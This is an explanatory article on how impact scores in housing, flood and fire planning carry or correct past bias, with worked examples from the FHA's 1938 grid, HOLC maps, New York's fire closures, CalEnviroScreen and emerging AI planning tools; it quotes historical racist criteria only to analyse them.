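# Equity in AI-assisted planning: how impact scores repeat or correct past bias in housing and infrastructure

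## What is an impact score in planning?

In urban and infrastructure planning, an impact score is a number that summarises the expected effects of a plan, or the need of a place or a person. Officials use it to rank or select plans, places or people. For example, governments use impact scores to choose which flood defences to build, which neighbourhoods get climate money and who gets housing first. The rule that turns measurements into a score is called the scoring function. Many scoring functions are simple arithmetic that anyone could redo in a spreadsheet. Others are statistical models that learn from past records, and a few governments have begun to test AI systems that assess proposals and recommend a decision. For all of them, the equity question is whether the rule carries the effects of past discrimination and neglect into new decisions or counteracts them.

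### From measurement to funding

Suppose a city can pay for one flood drain and three districts want it. The planning office first chooses two indicators, which are the measured quantities that go into a score: the number of homes that a severe storm would flood, and the share of households in poverty. Adding a count of homes to a percentage makes no sense, so the office normalises the figures, or puts them on a common scale. For each indicator, the district with the lowest figure gets 0, the one with the highest gets 1, and the other gets a proportional value in between. The office then multiplies each normalised figure by a weight, which sets how much that indicator counts, and adds the results. Each district's score is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are the normalised indicators and the w's are the weights.

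| District | Homes flooded (normalised) | Households in poverty (normalised) | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 400 (1.00) | 10% (0.00) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mill End | 250 (0.50) | 40% (1.00) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hilltop | 100 (0.00) | 30% (0.67) | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Riverside gets the drain under the first pair of weights, and Mill End gets it under the second. Mill End overtakes Riverside when the weight on flooded homes drops below two thirds. Flood risk and income are the same in the last two columns, so the ranking changes only because of the weights. The office might also set a cut-off score that a place must exceed to qualify. With a cut-off of 0.5, Riverside and Mill End qualify under either pair of weights, and Hilltop qualifies under neither. To rank sites for affordable homes, the office would follow the same steps with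 different indicators, perhaps local rents and the distance to a clinic.

Texas ranks flood projects statewide in this way. The Texas Water Development Board's *FMP Ranked List* (FMP stands for flood mitigation project) gives each project's raw figures, normalised scores, weighted total and rank. For a $31.3 million drainage scheme in Amarillo, it converts a raw value of 97.5 to 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 10. A draft table of weights for the board's *Proposed 2024 State Flood Plan* bases half of a project's score on how many structures, people, critical facilities and low-water crossings the project would take out of the floodplain. Another 2.5% depends on social vulnerability, which the board measures with an index from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, averaged over the project area. Harris County, which contains most of Houston, gives the same index a 20% weight in its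 formula for ranking flood projects, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Harris County approves new guideline for prioritizing flood control*.

A high rank does not guarantee funding, because governments often apply further rules after ranking projects. The *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy* (2025), from England's environment department, Defra, sets new rules for the flood programme that began in April 2026. Officials rank projects by benefit-cost ratio, the value of a project's benefits divided by its cost. They must then ensure that at least 20% of investment goes to the most deprived 20% of areas, and at least 40% to the most deprived 40%. Defra can fund all of the first £3 million of a selected new project's cost and 90% of the rest, so a £10 million project would need £700,000 from other sources. Contributions from local partners also raise a project's rank. This presumably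 favours places with richer partners, though the minimum shares limit the disadvantage to deprived areas. But these minimums only match the areas' share of the population, so they guarantee a proportional share of new spending and nothing extra to make up for earlier disadvantage.

### Four kinds of system

Planning tools differ mainly in where the scoring function comes from. In a points formula, such as the Texas flood list, officials write the function themselves, setting fixed points or weights for the features of a project or an applicant.

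A composite index combines several indicators into a single score, usually for a place rather than a particular project. California's CalEnviroScreen scores census tracts, US statistical areas of roughly 4,000 people, on exposure to pollution and on social factors that make pollution more harmful. The state designates the top-scoring quarter as "disadvantaged" and gives projects there priority for its climate funds. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024), a report on how US governments use scoring tools, cites an analysis of 2,007 tracts which found that the designation raised funding by 104%, or about $2.08 billion over four years. An index can also serve as one indicator inside a points formula, as the CDC's does in Texas.

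Neither a points formula nor a composite index needs machine learning, though people often call both "AI". Le and Espinoza do so openly, using a definition broad enough to cover fixed rules. *A Governance Framework for Urban AI in Climate-Resilient Housing and Infrastructure Prioritization* (2026), a preprint, applies the term "Urban AI" to any computed procedure that uses city data to rank projects, and states explicitly that not all such tools are machine learning. A headline about an algorithm that allocates housing or flood money may therefore refer to a weighted sum.

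A predictive model gets its scoring function from past records. In *Artificial Intelligence and Planning Practice*, a memo for the American Planning Association, Wasserman and Flaxman explain machine learning as the reverse of ordinary programming. An ordinary program applies human-written instructions to inputs to produce outputs, while machine learning uses past inputs and their outputs to produce the program. Officials therefore no longer set each weight by hand, and the most important choice becomes the target variable, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict.

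Nevada's school funding shows how much that choice can matter. The state used to give schools extra money based on pupils' family income. It then switched to a commercial model from Infinite Campus that defined need much more narrowly, with failure to graduate as its target variable. Le and Espinoza report that the number of pupils who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000 and that districts cut programmes. A target variable is often a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of one that nobody measures. Child-welfare officials in Los Angeles County, for example, use a prediction of foster-care placement to decide which cases are most urgent. If the target were hospital stays instead, the model might rank different children first.

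The fourth kind is the planning agent, an AI system that proposes, evaluates or ranks plans. Developers usually build one with a language model, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or both. The English tool that reads applications for house extensions and recommends a decision is an early official example. Research designs go further. *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (Yang, Li and Biljecki, 2025) describes agents that would recommend sites and divide up resources. The agent searches among proposals that break no zoning or environmental rule for the proposal p with the largest value of w₁o₁(p) + w₂o₂(p) + … + wₙoₙ(p). Each o measures how well the proposal meets one objective, such as equity or sustainability, and stakeholders set the weights. The agent must also produce a chain of reasoning that people can inspect. Still, it uses the same weighted sum that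 ranked Riverside and Mill End, so its weights can go wrong in the same ways as weights in a spreadsheet.

### Two meanings of "historical bias"

One meaning is real inequality that past decisions left behind, such as unequal flood risk in England. The Environment Agency's *Tackling flood risk inequality* (2026) reports that two decades of research have linked flood risk to deprivation, and that the latest analysis still finds the link. Funding rules seem to have played some part. The UK government said in October 2025 that the old application process was so complex that it disadvantaged councils with few resources, and that poorer communities struggled to build the defences they needed.

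The other meaning is records that misdescribe what happened. Private fair housing groups and the US Department of Justice handled 20,805 complaints of housing discrimination in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) warns against reading the drop as a decline in discrimination, because federal funding cuts had forced some of the groups that take complaints to close temporarily and most to cut services. Definitions can also distort a record. Le and Espinoza point out that if a city counts only shelter users as homeless, its data omit people who avoid shelters because they feel unsafe there.

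The two problems need different fixes. If an accurate map shows that poor districts flood more, a scoring function can use it to send money to those districts. In that case, the scoring rule needs attention, including which indicators it uses and how heavily it weights them. If the records are faulty, changing the weights can backfire. When residents of a neglected district have stopped reporting blocked drains, giving reports more weight moves the district further down the list. A neighbourhood can have both problems, with the worst drains and the fewest recorded complaints.

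A score encodes bias when it repeats past patterns of allocation, so that the people who went without before go without again. This can happen without intent or machine learning. Shirley Ronquillo, a resident of the Aldine area, told Harris County's commissioners that her neighbourhood had long gone without flood protection while more affluent ones got it. A formula that ranked projects by the value of the property they protect could easily continue that pattern, even with perfectly accurate data. Le and Espinoza warn that a predictive model trained on past cases may also pick out people who resemble earlier recipients of help, and so exclude those whose needs look different.

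A score reverses bias when it shifts resources towards those who lost out, but it can also overshoot and disadvantage another group. Greg Travis, a Houston city councilman, made roughly that complaint about Harris County's 20% weight, arguing that it shortchanged his largely middle-class district, which Hurricane Harvey had hit hard. Ronquillo and Travis could both be right about their own districts. Judging whether the formula corrects past bias or overshoots requires comparing what each area received before with what it receives under the score, taking into account how badly each one floods.

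Yang and colleagues argue that statistical learning replicates historical allocations, while agents that reason step by step can apply principles of equity and challenge unjust patterns. Theirs is a position paper, and it does not test this comparison experimentally. Their formula also treats equity as one of several weighted objectives. If stakeholders give equity a weight near zero, an agent that maximises the weighted sum will almost ignore it, however well the agent reasons.

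### What governments use in late 2026

Most of the tools that divide up large sums are the older, simpler ones. England uses its benefit-cost ranking, with a minimum for deprived areas, across a national programme. The Environment Agency's *£1.4bn flood investment unleashed to protect homes and businesses*, from March 2026, put the first year under the new rules at more than 600 projects and £830 million for flood schemes. Texas uses its ranked list, and California uses its index. New York City allots supportive housing using a standardised assessment of people's health and their contacts with public services. The ranking step in the English, Texan and Californian systems is arithmetic.

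Planners in England use AI mainly to read documents. The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* announced in June 2026 that a tool called Extract was available to every council in England. Extract converts old planning papers and maps, some with handwritten notes, into usable data, but it does not score anything. PlanAI, a language model that the University of Liverpool built with planners in Cambridge, summarises public comments on draft plans. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), from the housing ministry (MHCLG), reports that PlanAI processed three consultations in 16 minutes in a trial, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, and that five more authorities began testing it early in 2026. PlanAI does not rank plans either, but it can map where comments came from so that planners can see which areas they have not heard from.

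Augmented Planning Decisions comes closer to a planning agent. The government's AI team, on its page *Building better planning*, lists Extract as "Live" and this tool as "Alpha", an early test phase. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British company Faculty are developing it under an £8.2 million contract, and trials began in May 2026 in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. The tool handles householder applications, such as loft conversions and extensions, and does not choose where drains or affordable homes go. Householder applications make up nearly 70% of all planning applications in England. According to Faculty's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system*, the tool recommends accepting an application, accepting it with conditions or declining it, and the planning officer can amend or overrule the recommendation.

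By the autumn Google DeepMind was presenting what is evidently the same tool under the name PlanAssist. Larter and Thacker (2026), writing for the company in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that it cut the time to assess householder applications by up to 58%. Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, reports that 12 more English authorities are to get it. National rollout could follow from 2027 if the tests go well. The 58% figure measures only officers' time, so it doesn't show whether the recommendations treat applicants in different neighbourhoods alike.

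It is not entirely clear how much judgement the tool will take over. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) promises that officers will still weigh competing considerations. Yet the ministry's contract notice, as reported by the architecture magazine Dezeen, lists "evaluating planning balance" and "decision reasoning" among the processes to automate. The two are compatible if the tool drafts an assessment and the officer revises it. How much judgement the tool takes over would then depend largely on how often busy officers depart from its draft.

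Other projects are at an earlier stage or still under scrutiny. Lepone (2026), in *New AI tool could help councils flag risks in social housing*, reported in June that authorities in Cambridge were developing a predictive model to guide maintenance for social housing tenants. In late November, the London Assembly announced in *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) that its planning committee would continue to investigate AI in London's planning. The agents proposed by Yang and colleagues, which would choose sites and divide budgets, are still a research proposal.

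## How did earlier scores steer housing and public works?

In the 1930s, US housing officials used a weighted sum, like the one that ranked Riverside and Mill End, to decide which home loans the government would insure. They put crosses on a paper form and added up the points. In the 1970s, New York City used mathematical models to help decide which fire companies to close. Neither case involved machine learning.

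### How the FHA scored a neighbourhood

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured mortgages, repaying lenders if borrowers defaulted. Its *Underwriting Manual* (1938) sets out the full scoring method. For an ordinary owner-occupied house, staff filled in separate grids for the building, the location and the borrower. A fourth grid combined the three results with the terms of the loan.

The location grid had eight features. Appraisers rated each from 1 (barely acceptable) to 5 (excellent), or marked it "Reject". The score was L = Σ wᵢrᵢ/5, where w is a feature's weight and r its rating, so a 3 on a feature with a weight of 20 added 12 points. The weights added up to at most 100. A single "Reject", or a total below 50 on any grid, was enough to refuse the loan. The fourth grid gave the most weight to the lowest of the three earlier scores, which limited how far a reliable borrower could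 make up for a low-rated street.

Three of the eight features, worth 35 of the 100 points, depended partly on race. For "Protection from Adverse Influences", worth 20 points, appraisers had to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby and predict whether they would move in. Hills, parks and wide roads could raise the rating, partly because they kept such groups out. For civic, social and commercial centres, worth 5, a school with many pupils of an "incompatible racial element" counted against the area. For "Appeal", worth 10, an area rated higher if neighbours shared "racial characteristics".

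The borrower grid also took race into account. Someone buying a home among a "class or race of people" that might reduce their attachment to it got a lower rating for motivation, and could be refused on that ground alone. For new subdivisions, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) recommended deed restrictions that barred anyone except "the race for which they are intended". These practices predated 1938. The FHA's *Underwriting Manual* (1936) already gave protection from adverse influences a weight of 20 and treated deed restrictions on "racial occupancy" as a favourable sign.

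An invented street, Elm Row, illustrates how these entries could affect a score. The first feature, economic stability, could earn up to 40 points, but a senior official lowered that maximum in cities with weaker prospects. In this example, the maximum for Elm Row's city is 30. The two right-hand columns describe the same houses, buses and drains, but in the last column Black families live on the next street and their children attend the local school.

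| Feature | Maximum | All-white surroundings | Black families nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative economic stability | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Protection from adverse influences | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Freedom from special hazards | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Civic, social and commercial centres | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Transportation | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Utilities and conveniences | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Taxes and special assessments | 5 | 3 | 3 |
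| Appeal | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| **Total** | **90** | **65** | **47** |

Elm Row passes with 65 points, but with 47 the FHA refuses to insure any mortgage there, however good the house or the borrower. In a city with the full 40 points for economic stability, the totals would be 71 and 53, and both would pass. But the appraiser could still refuse the loan by marking "Reject", and the FHA told appraisers to do so without hesitation where a location had little protection.

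That veto makes the weights a poor guide to what mattered. The Federal Housing Administration acknowledged this, explaining that it gave high weights to features that varied by degree and low weights to important features that were mainly grounds to accept or refuse. Anyone auditing a points formula today has to check its vetoes as well as its weights.

Staff also used judgement at other points in the process. Examiners checked applications against maps of ineligible areas before any appraiser visited, and could recommend refusal at that stage. The FHA also suggested that staff form an overall opinion of a category and then check it against the individual features, so an appraiser could decide on a rating and then assign points to match it.

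The location score was meant to forecast mortgage risk over the next 20 to 25 years. The FHA told appraisers that a change in racial occupancy generally lowered property values, and it measured harm by that loss of value without counting what excluded families lost. Refusing insurance could also help cause the decline that the score predicted, because buyers in a refused area would find it harder to borrow.

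### The HOLC maps and the dispute over them

"Redlining", the denial of credit because of who lives in an area, probably takes its name from the maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). The HOLC refinanced mortgages during the Depression, and by 1936 it had taken on about a tenth of all non-farm home loans. Between 1935 and 1940 it also mapped 239 cities, using information from thousands of local brokers and appraisers. It graded each neighbourhood from A, the least risky for lenders, to D, the most risky. C areas were coloured yellow and D areas red.

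Race often determined an area's grade. The official description of a C area included "infiltration of a lower grade population", and in a D area this had already happened. The appraisers wrote that one D area in Tacoma, Washington, might have been a low C without its Black and immigrant families.

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, tried to measure how the grades affected neighbourhoods. They took digitised maps of 149 cities and compared people living within a quarter of a mile on either side of borders between grades, from 1910 to 2010. Simply comparing the two sides would be misleading because they differed before HOLC drew the maps. Near the borders between C and D areas, the Black share of residents was about 3 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and 6 or 7 points higher by 1930.

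They dealt with this in two ways. First, they drew a half-mile grid over each city and picked out the grid lines that HOLC had not used as borders. They gave more weight to lines whose two sides had differed before 1940 in the same way as the two sides of real borders. Second, they looked only at the real borders that their statistical model rated least likely to exist. The two sides of these borders had hardly differed beforehand, and HOLC may have drawn some of them just to close off a shape on the map.

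At the real C–D borders, the gap in the Black share reached about 11 points in 1970, while at the comparison lines it had closed by 1960. The unlikely borders gave a similar result, with a gap of about 9 points in 1970. House values on the D side were about 16% lower in 1930 and 27% lower in 1980, while a similar initial gap at the comparison lines disappeared. Most of these gaps shrank after 1970, perhaps because of the fair-lending laws of 1968 to 1977.

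The yellow areas suffered as well. Almost no Black people lived on either side of the B–C borders in 1930, yet by 1970 their share was 8 points higher on the C side. In 2010 home ownership was still about 7 points lower on the C side, or 3.5 points lower counting only the unlikely borders. Aaronson and colleagues could not explain why the effect on housing was larger at these borders than at the C–D borders. They estimate that the maps account for 15% to 30% of the overall difference in Black share and home ownership between C and D neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980.

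Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, blame the FHA instead. They found that from the start, the FHA did not insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived. In many cities it judged neighbourhoods on block-by-block data from the census and federal relief programmes, and its pattern of insuring mortgages barely changed once the HOLC maps existed. HOLC lent widely in those neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners. They conclude that the maps had little effect on where either agency did business. Related research by Fishback and others, summarised in NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), finds that the maps locked in existing patterns of segregation rather than creating them.

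These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fishback and colleagues studied where two federal programmes operated, while the border comparisons measure all the effects of being on the worse side of a line, including what private lenders did. Historians disagree about whether those lenders saw the maps. One found that officials allowed only 50 to 60 copies of each map, and another found that regulators taught lenders to draw their own maps using the same four categories.

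Comparing areas on either side of a border cannot separate the effects of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) from those of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) where both agencies drew the same line. In Chicago, Aaronson and colleagues found that the FHA and HOLC maps gave the same grade to areas with 82% of the population. Few other FHA maps survive, so researchers cannot easily repeat this check elsewhere.

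A newer objection, from Cragun and Barnett (2025) in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, is that border comparisons severely overstate the maps' effect. They rebuilt the 1940 census blocks of Birmingham, Alabama, by hand and found that home ownership was lower on the worse-graded side of the borders in 2010, but also in 1940, when the maps had had little time to affect it. This is a strong objection to studies that look only at recent data, but a weaker one to Aaronson and colleagues, who found such early gaps themselves and built their comparison lines to match them. Cragun and Barnett also warn against subtracting the old gap, because housing inequality might have grown anyway. But the gaps at the comparison lines closed, when they should have widened if inequality had grown everywhere.

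The local brokers may also have foreseen decline that census figures could not show. HOLC mapped only cities of 40,000 people or more, so Aaronson and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing 27 mapped cities just above that size with 26 unmapped cities just below it. From 1930 to 1980, home ownership rose from 48% to 55% in the mapped cities and from 46% to 58% in the unmapped ones. The researchers found little sign of a similar shift around a population of 25,000, where no rule applied. Although it rests on 53 small cities, this result is hard to explain if only the FHA mattered, because the threshold was HOLC's.

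The maps probably did some harm of their own, but the FHA's grid is more clearly linked to a decision, because a score below 50 ruled out mortgage insurance. By 1949 the agency was insuring the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

### Fire companies in New York

New York's fire models did not include race. In 1968 the city hired the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had worked mainly for the military, and their partnership became the New York City-RAND Institute. Kolesar was on the team, and he and Green describe the problem it faced in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004). Fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources barely grew. Some fire companies, each a crew with its own engine or ladder truck, were answering more than 8,000 alarms a year.

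The team wanted a simple rule for how many companies an area needed. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, supplied one. If an area of size A has n stations, the average distance to a fire is roughly

D = c√(A/n),

where c is a constant. Each station covers A/n on average, and distances within an area grow with the square root of its size. Four times as many stations therefore halve the average distance.

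Each extra station shortens the average distance engines travel by less than the one before, so closures seem to do the least harm where there are already many stations. If two districts are the same size, and one has nine stations and the other four, closing one station raises the average distance by 6% in the first district (√(9/8) ≈ 1.06) and by 15% in the second. A planner or AI agent trying to even out distances would close the station in the first district, because engines there would still have less far to go.

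The effect of the closure looks even smaller when measured in minutes. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, a field study in New York, found that an engine on a short run takes 2√(D/a) to travel a distance D, where a is its acceleration, so time grows more slowly than distance. Combined with the square-root rule, this means that closing one of the nine stations adds only about 3% to the time of a short run.

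The simple rule leaves out how often the district burns. If several companies are already at fires, the next engine comes from further away. The team knew this, and *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* gives a fuller formula:

T = α + β[A/(n − λS)]^γ.

λ is the rate of alarms and S is the total time that companies spend on each one, so λS is the average number of companies busy. The other Greek letters are constants fitted to New York data. If three of nine companies are usually out, closing one leaves five available instead of six, and the square-root rule gives an increase in distance of 10%, not 6%. So the charge that RAND ignored workload is too broad. The city also based some of its changes to the number and location of companies partly on this fuller model.

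The formula uses only the average number of busy companies, so when that average is three, it doesn't account for nights when eight are out at once. It also treats λ and S as fixed, although both would rise if slower arrivals let fires spread. The team had a detailed simulation and queueing models that could represent busy companies, but Green and Kolesar recall that it used much simpler models to settle the big questions of how many companies the city needed and where.

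The RAND team used response time as a proxy for deaths and damage. Thomson (2012), in *Fire Engineering*, quotes a 1975 article in which the team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". The team looked for areas with good response times that could lose a company and still be as well served as other areas of similar hazard. Thomson points out that, in better years, the city had put extra companies where fires were most common, which made response times there short. When money ran out, those short times made the same areas candidates for cuts.

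The city cut 35 fire companies between 1972 and 1975. In 1975 it also cut one firefighter from each crew, leaving four on engines and five on ladder trucks. Deborah and Roderick Wallace, who spent years analysing the fire records, found that the closures were mainly in areas with many fires. Most of the areas that lost protection were also among the city's poorest, according to Thomson. The Wallaces argued that the cuts worsened nearly every measure of firefighting and set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighbourhood to the next. They also complained that RAND had checked its models only against its own simulation.

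That last complaint goes too far, at least for the travel models. Kolesar and Blum used real measurements as well as simulated ones, and the team timed fire engines on the streets. These checks showed that the models predicted travel correctly, but not that they predicted losses. Green and Kolesar dismiss their critics in the modellers' own retrospective. They write that left-leaning commentators cast the team as "cold-blooded Dr. Strangeloves", and they call the project a success that saved $5 million a year on a $375 million budget. Members of the team, led by Jan Chaiken, debated the Wallaces in *Management Science* in 1980.

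RAND only later studied how response distance related to fire damage. *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) used records of 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970 and estimated that only 3% to 7% were already serious when the first company set out, so in most cases a quick arrival could still matter. The study came out after the closures, but its data predate them, so it cannot show whether they made the fires worse.

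The cuts cannot have started the rise in fires, because alarms had nearly doubled before the first closure. They may well have made it worse, but the timing and location of the fires are not enough to determine by how much. There is better evidence that the cuts fell on the places with the most fires.

The same thing happened decades later. Thomson mapped six fire companies that the city closed in 2003 and 20 more that it proposed to close in 2011. Twenty-one of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In census tracts with an above-average number of serious fires, 22% of residents were poor, compared with 14% elsewhere. The 2011 list took workload into account, but the fire department's workload measure gave a run for burnt food the same weight as a run for a serious fire.

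The prejudice in the FHA's form was visible in its instructions. Deleting the racial entries would have removed the open discrimination, but the points for residents' incomes and job security would still have favoured better-off areas. New York's formulas contained only areas, fire companies, alarms and times, so they had no openly discriminatory entry to delete. If the Wallaces were right, the harm came from what the city did not measure, and it should have counted deaths, injuries and burnt homes before choosing which fire companies to close.

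## How do indicators, scales, weights and cut-offs decide who is helped?

New York's fire formulas had no measure of who would suffer from a closure. Many newer scoring functions do include an equity indicator, but how much it counts depends on the arithmetic around it. Yang and colleagues would have their planning agents rate each plan with a "value alignment score":

VAS(p) = Σ wᵢ × (oᵢ(p) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

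Here p is a plan, oᵢ(p) is its result on objective i, such as economic value or access to clinics, and wᵢ is that objective's weight. Σ means the sum over all objectives. The fraction normalises each result so that a result at the bound minᵢ earns 0 and a result at the bound maxᵢ earns 1.

### Bounds as hidden weights

Suppose an agent compares two plans. Plan A yields $80 million in economic value and puts 40% of low-income residents within reach of a clinic. Plan B yields $50 million and puts 60% within reach. Each objective has a weight of 0.5, and the economic scale runs from $0 to $100 million. The last two columns differ only in the bounds of the clinic-access scale.

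| Plan | Economic value | Clinic access | Score with clinic scale 0–100% | Score with clinic scale 30–70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 million | 40% | 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = **0.600** | 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.25 = **0.525** |
| B | $50 million | 60% | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 = **0.550** | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.75 = **0.625** |

The choice between the two clinic scales determines whether A or B wins, and both scales are defensible. One covers every possible result, and the other covers the results a planner might realistically expect.

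This happens because one unit of an objective is worth the objective's weight divided by its range. On the wide scale, one percentage point of clinic access counts as much as $1 million. On the narrow scale, it counts as much as $2.5 million. Plan B gives up $30 million for 20 extra points, so it wins whenever a point is worth more than $1.5 million, which is the case when the clinic range is narrower than about 67 points. A planner could get the same effect by keeping the wide scale and raising the clinic weight from 0.5 to about 0.71. Readers therefore can't infer much about priorities from equal weights unless they also know the bounds.

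Yang and colleagues have stakeholders set the weights but give no rule for choosing the bounds, which could leave that choice to whoever configures the software. The choice matters early in the process because their agent ranks the proposals, then presents the top one to planners, citizens and policymakers for review.

A common shortcut is to take the bounds from the plans being compared, as the planning office did with its three districts. Plans A and B then tie at 0.5. Adding a poor plan that yields $20 million and reaches 40% stretches the economic scale, and B beats A by 0.75 to 0.50. If the poor plan instead yields $50 million and reaches 20%, it stretches the clinic scale, and A wins by 0.75 to 0.50. Nobody would build either poor plan, but an agent that generates dozens of proposals could change the winner just by including some bad ones. Fixed bounds, published before the comparison,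 are safer.

### When a gain pays for a loss

A weighted sum also lets a good result on one objective offset a bad result on another. Suppose 35% of low-income residents can reach a clinic today. Plan D yields $100 million but closes a clinic, which cuts that share to 25%. On the wide scale, it scores 0.625 and beats both A and B, even though the residents who lose access may receive none of the money.

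Multiplying the two normalised results instead of adding them makes this harder. A then scores 0.32, B 0.30 and D 0.25, so D, the plan that closes a clinic, comes last. Multiplying is only a partial safeguard, because a $100 million plan that left 33% within reach would still beat A.

Planners could be stricter by setting a floor, such as a rule against any plan that reduces clinic access below today's 35%. Yang and colleagues already have their agent discard any plan that breaks a zoning or environmental rule, so with this rule added, it would reject D before scoring it. The paper's overall grade for a decision has the same weakness as the sum, because it adds the value alignment score to a score for the quality of the agent's reasoning. A plan's good explanation could therefore offset its poor score on equity.

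### How California scores a neighbourhood

California's CalEnviroScreen scales its indicators by percentile instead of using fixed bounds, and it multiplies component scores to get the overall score. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current method for the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA). The tool relies on machine learning only for some of its input data. For example, the estimates of fine particle pollution come partly from a model that uses satellite measurements.

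The index covers about 9,100 census tracts and has 23 indicators, none of which is race. For each indicator, a tract gets a percentile, the percentage of tracts with a lower value. A tract where the hazard is absent gets 0. OEHHA then averages the percentiles within four groups. For one tract in Parlier, a farming town near Fresno, the averages are:

| Group | Examples of indicators | Number of indicators | Parlier's average |
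|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, pesticides, traffic | 8 | 64.6 |
| Environmental effects | Cleanup sites, hazardous waste | 6 | 41.0 |
| Sensitive populations | Asthma, low birth weight | 4 | 88.5 |
| Socioeconomic factors | Poverty, unemployment | 5 | 81.3 |

The first two groups make up the pollution score. Environmental effects get half weight because they show that pollutants are present, not necessarily that people come into contact with them. Parlier's pollution average is (64.6 + 0.5 × 41.0)/1.5 = 56.7. The other two groups make up the population score, and Parlier's average for them is (88.5 + 81.3)/2 = 84.9.

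OEHHA divides each average by the highest in the state and multiplies by 10, which gives Parlier 6.88 for pollution and 8.78 for population. Their product, 60.4, puts the tract in the top 5% statewide. OEHHA's parent agency, the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), decides which tracts to designate. It has used the top quarter of scores as its main cut-off, with some additions.

OEHHA multiplies because illness and poverty seem to make pollution more harmful. August and colleagues cite a study of older women in which the link between particle pollution and heart disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. They prefer percentiles partly because they trust the order of the measurements more than the gaps between them. They also want the index to identify places with many high readings, and a scale that preserved magnitudes could favour places with a few extreme readings.

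The second reason involves a choice about whom to help. A town with one catastrophic pollutant and few other problems may rank below a town with a dozen moderately bad readings. That ranking fits the state's definition of cumulative impact, but residents of the first town could reasonably object.

The grouping also creates hidden weights. Each of the eight exposure indicators makes up a twelfth of the pollution score, while each of the four health indicators makes up an eighth of the population score. Asthma therefore counts for more than ozone because it shares its group with fewer indicators, without anyone having to decide that it should.

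### What happens when researchers change the recipe

Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, tested how far such choices affect who qualifies. Because the state publishes its data and method, they could rebuild version 4.0 of the tool, which covered 8,035 tracts. Their copy reproduced every official designation.

They then tested three changes to the state's model, alone and in every combination. They replaced percentiles with standard scores, which measure how many standard deviations a tract lies from the average. They averaged the pollution and population scores instead of multiplying them. They also added survey estimates of asthma, heart disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), kidney disease and cancer. This gave eight models, including the state's own.

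| Change to the state's model | Tracts that change designation |
|---|---|
| Average instead of multiplying | 1.4% |
| Add the health indicators | 4.3% |
| Use standard scores instead of percentiles | 5.4% |
| Make all three changes | 9.8% |
| Switch under at least one of the seven alternatives | 16.1% |

The audit's headline figure of 16% counts the tracts moved by all the alternative models together. The most disruptive single model moves 9.8%, which is still a lot because only a quarter of tracts can qualify. The researchers think they underestimated how sensitive the results are to the choice of model, since they tried only a few of the possible ones.

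The choice of scale mattered most. For a typical indicator, the step from the 60th to the 80th percentile covers 0.6 standard deviations, while the step from the 80th to the 99th covers 2.6. Percentiles treat these steps as about equal, so very high pollution raises a tract's score only a little more than high pollution does. Multiplying the pollution and population scores instead of averaging them made the least difference overall, though it decided some cases. A tract with 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population missed the cut-off, while one with 6.5 and 6.1 qualified because its product was slightly higher. Averaging would have ranked the first tract above the second.

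Tracts near the cut-off were the most likely to gain or lose their designation when the model changed. A tract's rank could vary by 44 places out of 100 between models at the 75th percentile, compared with 18 places at the 95th. A tract like Parlier would probably qualify under most reasonable versions, but for tracts just above or below the cut-off, the designation is a much weaker guide to need.

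Huynh and colleagues also found that overlapping indicators have more influence than their nominal weights suggest. A randomly chosen designated tract has a worse education figure than a randomly chosen other tract about 91% of the time. For pesticide use, the figure is 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Low education goes along with poverty, poor health and several other indicators, so the index in effect counts the same disadvantage repeatedly. Pesticide use is mostly unrelated to the other indicators, so it does little to get a farming area with heavy spraying but otherwise average figures designated, whatever its nominal weight.

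### What a designation is worth

To estimate the effect on funding, the researchers compared tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it (a regression discontinuity design). These tracts should be similar apart from the designation, so a jump in funding at the cut-off is probably due to the designation. The researchers used version 3.0 of the index and climate funding from 2017 to 2021 because too little money had been distributed under version 4.0.

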